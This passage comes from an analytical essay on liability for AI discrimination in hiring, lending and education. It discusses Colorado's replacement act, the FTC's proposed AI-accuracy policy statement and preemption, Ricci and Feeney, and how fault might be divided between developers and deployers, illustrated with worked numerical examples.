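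Companies can't easily undo this division by contract. The act voids any clause that requires one company to cover another's liability for that other company's own part in unlawful discrimination. Without this rule, a large vendor could require every employer to reimburse it, and would then have little financial reason to fix its model. The act makes an exception for a developer whose customer used the system in an unintended way, provided the developer had supplied the required documents. Both companies can still buy insurance.

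The act creates no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and the attorney general must usually first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. That requirement expires in 2030. Colorado's other statutes determine whether an unintended skew is unlawful.

Illinois takes a simpler approach. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion and other decisions about workers. It also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups. The Act gives applicants a clear claim against the employer but doesn't divide fault between the employer and its vendor. Connecticut's 2026 law also relies on existing discrimination law, and employers there cannot defend themselves by blaming the automated tool. EPIC (2026), a privacy research group, says the broader state AI laws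 generally build on existing consumer protection and civil rights law.

### The federal argument, step by step

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order used Colorado's original law as its example, saying it could force models to produce false results. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that, contrary to the order's allegation, the law never expressly required companies to build in ideological bias, though it did require measures against algorithmic discrimination.

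The FTC responded in July 2026 with its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) sets out the reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. AI companies tell customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems are designed to meet users' objectives accurately.
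2. Reasonable customers therefore expect the system to aim for accurate output.
3. A company that steers the output towards an objective that users did not request and would not expect may mislead them, which Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits if the matter is important to them.
4. A company's wish to comply with state law does not excuse the deception.
5. If a state law requires a company to deceive people, federal law overrides it.

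A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it does, but the notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A line in the terms of service might not be enough. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the further the system departs from what users would expect, the more visible the notice must be.

The FTC is concerned with deliberate steering and does not treat errors caused by the limits of the technology as deceptive in themselves. Under this theory, a developer might therefore face a claim for correcting a skew without saying so, but not for carelessly choosing the objective that produced it. This would give developers a reason to leave a known skew uncorrected.

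The FTC also objects to the replacement act. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, it argues that section 6-1-1707 still exposes AI companies to liability for discriminatory outcomes caused by their customers. The section does, but only for uses that the developer intended or promoted, and only when the decision breaks another state law. The pressure to avoid unequal effects comes from Colorado's ordinary discrimination statutes, which would remain in force if a court struck down the new act.

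The FTC issued the statement only as a proposal. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on it, according to the FTC (2026), and the comment period closed on July 31, but the Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August. Even a final policy statement would be less binding than a rule. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) adds that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and the real one concerned a company's exaggerated claims about its customer service tool. Developers still have reason to take the statement seriously, because the FTC could sue them on the same theory.

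### Why hidden steering can be deceptive

A good defence of the statement begins with ordinary consumer protection. Sayyed (2026) argues that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues objectives they would not expect, and that AI products are not exempt from the law on deception. The FTC has acted against companies such as DoNotPay and Workado over misleading claims about what their AI could do. A false impression of a system's purpose can harm consumers as much as a false claim about its accuracy.

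For example, a vendor sells a lender what it calls the probability that each borrower will default. For one borrower the model's best estimate is 8%, but the vendor secretly reports 5% to narrow a gap between groups. The lender will charge too little for the risk and won't know why it is losing money. The vendor has misled the lender, even if its aim was admirable. The vendor could have reported the 8% and let the lender decide what to do, or told the lender about the adjustment.

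This argument requires only that customers were led to expect one thing and received another, so someone can accept it without believing that a model is neutral before its makers adjust it. But the argument is about secrecy, so it gives the FTC no reason to object to a correction that the vendor discloses. Sayyed also thinks that parts of the statement depart from the FTC's usual framework.

### No model is free of steering

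Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, argue that a usable language model has no original version for developers to distort, contrary to what the phrase "unaltered output" suggests. A model trained only to predict the next word is not suited to many of the tasks people want it for, and the post-training that makes it useful requires developers to choose which answers to prefer. The groups also argue that accuracy is easy to define for a medical test with a known right answer but harder to define for judging job applications.

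A model's output can also match its training text and still be wrong about the world. GPT-4o mini made the women in its invented CVs younger than the men, although the real workforce has no such age gap. Correcting this would move the output further from the training text and closer to the facts. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* likewise rejects the claim that removing bias makes a system less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) gives the example of a tenant-screening tool that approves white applicants and rejects similar Black applicants, and calls it bizarre to treat a company that fixes such a tool as deceiving anyone.

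These replies refute the idea that less intervention always means more accuracy, but they don't show that every correction is accurate or that customers can't be misled about one. A developer makes choices when it trains a default-risk model, but if its best estimate is 8%, reporting 5% would still be wrong.

Customers' expectations are also disputed. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law objects that the FTC has not documented any consumer who was deceived because a company tried to comply with civil rights or state AI laws. ACLU (2026) argues that people may reasonably expect an AI tool to obey discrimination law. It points out that the FTC itself accepts that consumers would not expect output clearly outside First Amendment protection, and that discriminatory hiring decisions are not protected speech. If that is right, customers expect AI tools to comply with discrimination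 law, at least when the tools make such decisions.

### One shortlist scored in three ways

The ACLU cites a LinkedIn recommendation algorithm that promoted men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. A simplified version of this problem shows where each side's argument holds. A recruiter asks a tool for the two people most likely to do a job well. The original tool multiplies each person's chance of doing the job well by their chance of replying to a recruiter. A second version leaves out the chance of replying. A third leaves it out too and adds 15 points to each woman's score.

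| Candidate | Chance of doing the job well | Chance of replying | Original score | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 40% | 32 | 80 | 95 |
| Ben | 70% | 50% | 35 | 70 | 70 |
| Clara | 60% | 40% | 24 | 60 | 75 |
| David | 65% | 50% | 32.5 | 65 | 65 |

The original tool recommends Ben and David, whose average chance of doing the job well is 67.5%. The second version recommends Ana and Ben, who average 75%, so it reduces the skew against women and is better at what the recruiter asked for. The third recommends Ana and Clara, who average 70%, so it is less accurate than the second but more accurate than the original.

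The civil rights groups are right about the change from the original to the second version. The FTC's test, applied consistently, should lead to the same result, because the recruiter did not ask for people who reply quickly. If the vendor never mentioned that objective, the original tool is arguably the deceptive one. The vendor could reasonably answer that a recommendation is useless if the candidate never replies, but a recruiter who cared about replies could ask for them to count.

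The FTC's argument is much stronger against the third version if the vendor describes it as a ranking by ability, because that description would mislead the recruiter about why Clara appears above Ben. But civil rights law already addresses this case. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, and a court might well treat this ranking as such a test. A disclosure that satisfied the FTC would not make the adjustment lawful.

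In practice, nobody knows each candidate's true chance of doing the job well, so a vendor can't always tell which kind of correction it is making. This uncertainty gives the proposed statement much of its force. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) discusses the same worry in lending, where the FTC might think a lender is suppressing accuracy when it tests for bias and adjusts its results. A company worried about such a claim might decide not to test.

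### Can the FTC override Colorado's law?

The FTC's announcement says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." A conflict exists if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. The first kind of conflict is hard to show here, because SB 26-189 does not require any company to alter a model's output or to hide an alteration, and the FTC accepts that disclosure can prevent deception. A developer could correct a skew, tell its customers about the correction, and comply with both laws.

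The FTC would have a better chance with the second kind of conflict. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could argue that state liability pressures developers to alter output in ways that are difficult to disclose fully. But the same argument would apply to any liability for unequal effects, including under Title VII, and the FTC can't override another federal statute. EPIC argues that only Congress can displace state AI laws, and that attempts to persuade it to do so have failed. An agency's reading of an existing statute can sometimes show that a state law conflicts with that statute, but a court would first have to agree with the reading.

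The First Amendment raises a separate difficulty. Public Knowledge and its co-authors compare the statement to a rule requiring newspapers to disclose any objective that the government considers ideological. The comparison works reasonably well for a chatbot's answers about history or politics, but less well for a hiring score, which is mainly used to make a decision. The ACLU makes this distinction, arguing that developers' editorial choices are protected speech but that discrimination in hiring or lending is conduct that states can regulate. The FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

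### *Ricci v. DeStefano* and the equal protection objection

Another argument against laws like Colorado's is constitutional and doesn't depend on what customers expect. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection severely limits a state's power to treat people differently because of race. If a state makes companies liable for unequal effects, they have a reason to track their results by race and adjust decisions until the gap closes. The state would then be causing unequal treatment that it could not order directly. In a separate policy statement, which Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* dates to August 2026, the FTC objects that disparate impact liability prevents businesses from making decisions on merit.

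Colorado's original law was especially vulnerable to this argument. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of AI to expand an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. A critic could say the state was penalising some racial effects while permitting companies to seek others. SB 26-189 relies on older discrimination statutes and contains neither that exclusion nor a new duty to prevent unequal effects, so the objection now applies mainly to those statutes.

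The leading case on this tension is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters seeking promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the captain's exam, 16 of 25 white candidates passed (64%), compared with 3 of 8 Black candidates and 3 of 8 Hispanic candidates (37.5% each), an adverse impact ratio of 0.59. No Black candidate on either exam scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city feared a disparate impact suit, so it threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

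The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, five to four. Justice Kennedy held that the city had rejected the results because of the race of the people who had done well, which was disparate treatment under Title VII. An employer can do this only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the exams were related to the job and the city lacked strong evidence that it had refused to adopt an equally good alternative. The Court did not decide whether disparate impact law is constitutional, but Justice Scalia, concurring, warned that it would eventually have to.

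The decision makes it risky for an employer to discard a model's scores because it dislikes their racial pattern. But Kennedy also wrote that Title VII allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it "to provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race." New Haven changed its mind after candidates had studied for months and taken exams under announced rules, when it already knew who would benefit.

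### Choosing a model before anyone is scored

Kennedy's distinction supports the best reply to the constitutional objection. A developer can choose among equally accurate models partly by the size of the gap between groups, then score every applicant with the chosen model. It applies the same rule to everyone, and it takes no one's score away because it chooses the model before scoring anyone. If race is not an input, an applicant's race doesn't affect how the model scores them.

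This reply answers most of the objection about individual treatment, but less of the objection about motive. A rule that does not mention race can still be intentional discrimination if someone adopts it to harm a racial group. Critics argue that choosing a model because it helps one group necessarily harms another. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court rejected a similar challenge to a Virginia high school's admissions policy, which the school board had adopted partly to increase diversity. Admissions staff did not know applicants' race. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, which left the policy in place but did not settle the question nationally.

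The importance of timing is also less clear for software than for an exam, because companies update models that are already in use. A developer choosing a new model may know how the old one scored real people. Replacing the model for future applicants still differs from cancelling results that past applicants had earned. A company that reversed past approvals to improve its racial numbers would be much closer to New Haven's position.

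A lender choosing between the two credit models that each made 185 errors would therefore have a stronger defence if it chose before scoring new applicants and used the same model for everyone. It should also keep a record showing that the models perform equally well for its purposes. If the fairer model loses money, the lender has to explain why it accepted the loss, and a critic will find it easier to argue that race was the reason.

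Lenders face some risk under the federal credit rules even when the models are equally good, because the revised Regulation B still forbids using a neutral stand-in for race with intent to advantage a group. A rejected borrower from the group with the higher approval rate could argue that the lender chose its model to advantage the other group. The lender could answer that the model predicts repayment and does not stand in for race. A duty to search for less discriminatory models would be much easier to defend if regulators or courts confirmed that this answer is enough.

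## Arguments over whether the developer, the deployer or no one should answer

Colorado's new act requires courts to divide responsibility by fault, but it leaves them to decide what fault means when nobody intended the skew. Some judge fault by what a company intended and others by what it could have prevented, while sceptics doubt that the company caused the skew at all.

Suppose a company sells schools a maths app and trains it to maximise the number of lessons pupils complete. For each pupil, the app chooses between grade-level lessons and easier ones. At one school, 100 pupils speak English fluently, and 80 of them are ready for grade-level maths. Another 100 are still learning English, and 50 of them are ready. The app gives grade-level lessons to all 80 fluent pupils who are ready, but to only 30 of the 50 English learners who are ready. The other 20 can do the maths, but they read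 word problems slowly and sometimes give up. They would finish 70% of grade-level lessons and 90% of easier ones, so the app gives them easier ones.

The app is doing what the company trained it to do. If each of the 200 pupils gets 100 lessons and finishes 90, moving the 20 pupils up would reduce the total number of completed lessons from 18,000 to 17,600, about 2%. US federal law would probably not help these pupils, since the Education Department has rescinded its disparate impact rule for schools. The arguments about who should answer for the skew don't depend on that rule.

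### Intended and foreseen effects

If responsibility depends on intention, the company seems to have a complete defence. It wanted pupils to finish lessons, and nobody there wanted to hold English learners back. The leading US authority for this defence is the Supreme Court's decision in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above almost everyone else who passed. In 1973 Helen Feeney got the third highest score on one exam, but the state placed her behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had scored lower. About 98% of the state's veterans were men, largely because the armed forces had long restricted women's enlistment.

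A lower court ruled for Feeney because it considered the effect on women too inevitable to be unintended. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, seven to two. Justice Potter Stewart conceded that legislators must have known that most veterans were men. But he wrote that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a course of action at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," its harm to a group. An inevitable effect can support a strong inference of purpose, but Stewart found that the inference failed in this case because helping veterans was a legitimate aim and nothing in the law's history showed that legislators wanted to exclude women. *Feeney* interprets the Constitution, which restrains governments rather than private companies, but the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday failed under a similar rule.

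Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, would have made the state prove that sex played no part in its choice, because the foreseeable effect was so lopsided. He also pointed to milder options, such as the extra exam points that the federal government and about 41 states gave veterans. Marshall's approach would require the tutoring company to explain why it trained the app on completed lessons rather than on what pupils learned. This is a sensible rule of evidence, since the company knows its reasons and the pupils don't. But the company would still win if it had chosen completed lessons because they were easier to count.

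Philosophers draw a similar distinction in the doctrine of double effect, which they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. It holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In a standard example, one pilot bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, and another bombs a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die. Defenders think only the second pilot may drop the bombs.

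The doctrine protects the company less than *Feeney* does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that a harm isn't justified just because it was foreseen but not intended. The good must be in proportion to the harm, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer, a philosopher who has written on the ethics of war, argues that they must be willing to accept some risk or give up some of the benefit to do so. The company might therefore have to accept 2% fewer completed lessons to spare 20 pupils a year of work below their ability. These conditions resemble the later steps of the disparate impact test, so a developer that relies on the moral distinction between intended and foreseen harm still faces many of the demands it hoped to avoid.

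### Keeping the objective after measuring its skew

Suppose the company tests the app, discovers what is happening to the 20 pupils and keeps the objective anyway. Stewart's definition covers a decision maker who "selected or reaffirmed" a course of action, so it includes a decision to keep the objective. But keeping it is not intentional discrimination by itself, since Massachusetts had repeatedly extended its preference to new veterans despite the obvious effect on women. The pupils would need evidence that the company kept the objective partly because of whom it harmed. They could ask whether the company would have kept it if the 20 pupils had been fluent speakers. If the company had quickly fixed a similar fault that held back fluent pupils, its inaction here would be much harder to explain innocently.

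Measurement makes a greater difference morally. The company already knew its goal, but now it also knows that the app gets some of the completed lessons by giving pupils work that is too easy for them. By continuing, it adopts this as one of its means. The company could reply that it intends only the easier lessons and not the lost learning. This reply raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness, which is that some harms are so close to the means that it is hard to say someone intended one without the other.

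The philosopher Warren Quinn offered a way around the problem by asking whether the harm comes from deliberately involving people in something because their involvement serves one's purpose. The 20 pupils' easy lessons count towards the company's total, so their treatment serves its purpose. If the app had instead crashed more often for English learners, the company would have gained nothing from the crashes. On Quinn's view, knowingly steering pupils to easier work needs a stronger justification than failing to fix the crashes would.

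Judgments about intention are also unreliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Knobe's research shows that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A jury that thinks the company behaved badly may therefore find that it intended the harm, when the jury's real objection is that the company knew about the harm and did nothing.

### Exposing hidden motives or removing unnecessary barriers

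Disparate impact law seems to avoid these difficulties, since claimants don't have to prove intent. But people disagree about what the law is for. In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel treats unequal effects only as evidence that can "smoke out" intentional discrimination. On that view, the tutoring company would not be liable, because nobody chose completed lessons for their effect on English learners. Under the opinion, even a "convenient" practice can meet the business necessity standard, which would also protect the company, since completed lessons are easy to count.

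On the alternative view, the law exists to remove barriers that serve no real need, whatever anyone's motive. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court required no proof of intent and referred to "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers to employment". The former EEOC chair Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Completed lessons don't measure whether a pupil is ready for harder maths, so the company's innocent motive would not help it. This view fits *Griggs* better, as well as the procedure Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, which does not mention motive. The hidden-motive view is attractive mainly because it avoids the constitutional objection to liability for effects.

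In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) try to stay out of this dispute. (Yunsieg Kim is not the Kim who wrote *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*.) They argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than the human decisions it was designed for. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and a tester can run it again with altered inputs. It is also "flat", meaning that it is a single process rather than a mixture of stated criteria, mood, workplace culture and unconscious bias. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court found no common practice to challenge because thousands of managers had used their own discretion, so women who worked for the company could not sue together. Kim and Eisler think a single algorithm solves that problem. They leave open whether the law should also correct structural inequality, because algorithms make disparities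 easier to detect in either case.

They are right about detection, as long as the tester examines the whole system as people use it. The language models that Karvonen and Marks tested, for example, showed large gaps in hiring only with realistic prompts. But flatness makes it harder to infer a motive from a disparity. An unexplained gap in a manager's decisions may well come from prejudice, whereas the gap in the app's lesson assignments comes from its objective and data, so it is weak evidence of what anyone at the company wanted. Better tests of algorithms will therefore be most useful to claimants if the law also covers unnecessary barriers that nobody chose for their effect.

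Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, defend a concern with effects. They call an intent test "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI, partly because complex systems are hard to explain in a way that would support an inference about a person's purpose. They also identify a difficulty for anyone who wants to remove barriers. In the civil rights era, abolishing a rule like Duke Power's diploma requirement often made hiring both fairer and more accurate. A more accurate model may instead widen the gap between groups by picking up more of the real inequalities that predict an outcome.

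Retraining the tutoring app to recognise which pupils are ready for grade-level lessons would move up the 20 English learners who can do the work, which is fairer and more accurate. But even an app that judged readiness perfectly would give those lessons to 80% of fluent pupils and 50% of English learners, a ratio of 0.625. It could raise the English learners' rate to 80% only by giving 30 of them work they are not ready for. Banks and colleagues argue that disparate impact law offers little guidance on such conflicts between measures of fairness. If the law's purpose is to remove unnecessary barriers, though, it offers some. The 20 pupils have a strong complaint, but the remaining difference in rates does not by itself show that the app is keeping anyone out unnecessarily.

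### Many hands and missing information

If intention is the wrong test, responsibility could depend on who was able to prevent the harm. That test is hard to apply when so many people contributed to the result that no single person seems responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes how machine learning makes this problem worse. Designing, training, testing, deploying and monitoring a model are separate stages, and a group of developers may train it many times with different settings. Developers also rely on shared toolkits. Large technology companies often maintain these toolkits and advertise them as general-purpose, but people frequently misuse them for narrow tasks.

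At the tutoring company, a manager may have chosen completed lessons as the training objective because the app already recorded them, and an engineer may have accepted a toolkit's default settings. The school then praised classes that completed the most lessons. None of these people did anything unusual. The fact that several people contributed is a better excuse for an employee than for the company, which can answer for its staff's combined choices without anyone having to identify one person to blame. It is harder to decide whether the company or the school should answer.

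The company and the school each control something the other doesn't. Only the company can change the objective for every school. The school knows which pupils are still learning English, and its teachers may notice that a pupil is bored. Parents have very little control and see only their own child's lessons.

Kim and Eisler say job applicants similarly may not know that an algorithm assessed them, and can't see how it treated others. They think this explains the shortage of successful lawsuits better than any defect in the law does. They would let testers submit fictitious profiles, much as civil rights groups have long sent testers to pose as renters. A tester could enrol invented pupils who solve every problem correctly but slowly, then record which lessons they get. Kim and Eisler would also require organisations to report outcomes by group, and give regulators a right to see aggregate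 results but not the source code. These measures would help find the skew, but someone would still have to pay to correct it.

### Joint liability, shares by fault or the deployer alone

In the economics of accident law, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Suppose 200 schools use the app, each has 20 misplaced pupils, and a year of work below their level does each pupil $500 of harm, for a total of $2 million. Checking and correcting its own pupils' lessons would cost each school $15,000, or $3 million for all 200. The company could retrain and test the app for $600,000, so it should make the change.

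The answer can differ for another use of the same app. If one school, without telling the company, used the app's records to decide who could take advanced maths, that school could avoid the harm more easily than anyone else, by using a proper test instead.

Holding only the deployer liable is the simplest rule for pupils, who know which school they attend. But each school would face $10,000 in claims, less than the $15,000 cost of correcting the lessons and far less than the cost of retraining the app. Schools would have to bargain with the company together or move to a competitor. A large district might manage this, but a small one probably couldn't.

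Under joint liability, a pupil can recover the whole loss from either the company or the school, which can then seek a contribution from the other. The pupil doesn't have to work out who did what, and still gets paid if the company goes bankrupt. But the school may end up paying for harm caused by a training objective it never chose.

Dividing liability by fault, as Colorado does, is fairer to the school but can leave the company with too little reason to act. If a court found the company 25% at fault for $2 million of harm, the company would owe $500,000, less than the $600,000 it would cost to prevent the harm. A court can avoid this by treating the failure to make a cheap correction as the main fault, which would increase the company's share.

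The company and the school should probably be jointly liable to the pupil, then divide the damages according to what each could have prevented and at what cost. Courts would need to estimate those costs, so the company should have to produce its figures.

### Whether society is the cause

A sceptic could object that the company didn't cause the gap, because English learners had often received worse teaching before the app arrived and the app only reflected the result. In law, this view appears as the robust causality requirement that the Office of Legal Counsel wants to apply to Title VII. *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* finds the same reasoning in Supreme Court cases on race-conscious remedies. The Court has held institutions responsible for their own past discrimination, but has treated discrimination by society in general as "too amorphous" a reason for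 such remedies.

The sceptic is right about part of the gap. The app gave grade-level lessons to 50 fewer English learners than fluent pupils. Thirty of the 50 reflect a difference in readiness that predates the app, but the objective held back the other 20. Xiang distinguishes population disparities, which are real differences between groups, from measurement error, where the data misrepresent reality. The company made a measurement error when it treated completed lessons as a sign of what pupils could do, and Xiang expects people to object less to correcting such errors than to correcting for real differences. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and to do so the company would have to test pupils' maths separately from their reading.

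The app can also prolong the differences it reflects, because it decides what pupils study. Suppose ten of the English learners who were not ready in September could catch up by January with harder lessons. The app won't offer those lessons as long as the pupils finish more of the easy ones, so they stay behind.

*Griggs* dealt with a similar effect in employment. In the passage reproduced in Open Casebook's *Employment Module*, the Court held that employers may not keep neutral practices that "freeze" the results of earlier discriminatory ones. Xiang makes the related argument that people who use an algorithm should answer for the biased decisions it makes now, but not for biased past decisions in its data.

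Even this division can be hard to apply. Xiang imagines a local court system that uses a tool to predict reoffending. The tool was trained on national data, so most of its bias came from elsewhere, but some came from the area's own records of racially biased policing. A developer has a good defence if its system accurately measures what the decision requires and does not make an existing difference worse, but the tutoring company can't use that defence for the 20 pupils who were ready.

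### The incentive not to measure

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for skew. Xiang reports that fear of liability for using data on race, sex and similar characteristics has led practitioners to avoid measuring or correcting bias. A company also has reason to worry that if it finds a gap and doesn't correct it, its own results will become evidence against it.

Banks and colleagues warn that a court might treat retraining a model to narrow a racial gap as discrimination too. They point to *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed the effects test in the Voting Rights Act and emphasised evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. That case concerned electoral districts and did not change employment law, but they think its reasoning could spread.

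Suppose the tutoring company has a 5% chance of losing a $2 million claim if nobody measures the skew, so its expected cost is $100,000. If it measures the skew and does nothing, its records might raise the chance to 50% and the expected cost to $1 million. If it measures and then retrains the app in time to prevent the harm, it pays $600,000. A company that cared only about money would choose not to measure, because that option has the lowest expected cost.

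One response is to abolish liability for effects, but this would also remove much of the financial reason to correct them. If liability depended on intent alone, companies would gain even more from not measuring skew, since a company can hardly have chosen a skew it never measured. Ignorance is not a defence under disparate impact law, but it lowers the chance that anyone will discover the skew. Compulsory reporting of the kind Kim and Eisler propose would remove that advantage. The tutoring company would then retrain the app, because retraining would cost $600,000 and the expected liability would be $1 million.

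Lawmakers could also reduce penalties for companies that find a skew and promptly correct it. This protection should depend on what the system does, not on which facts it uses, because the tutoring app, like the health-risk score, could be skewed without any record of who belongs to which group. In 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they predicted a valid outcome and did not rely on protected characteristics or close substitutes. The department dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020, as Xiang recounts.
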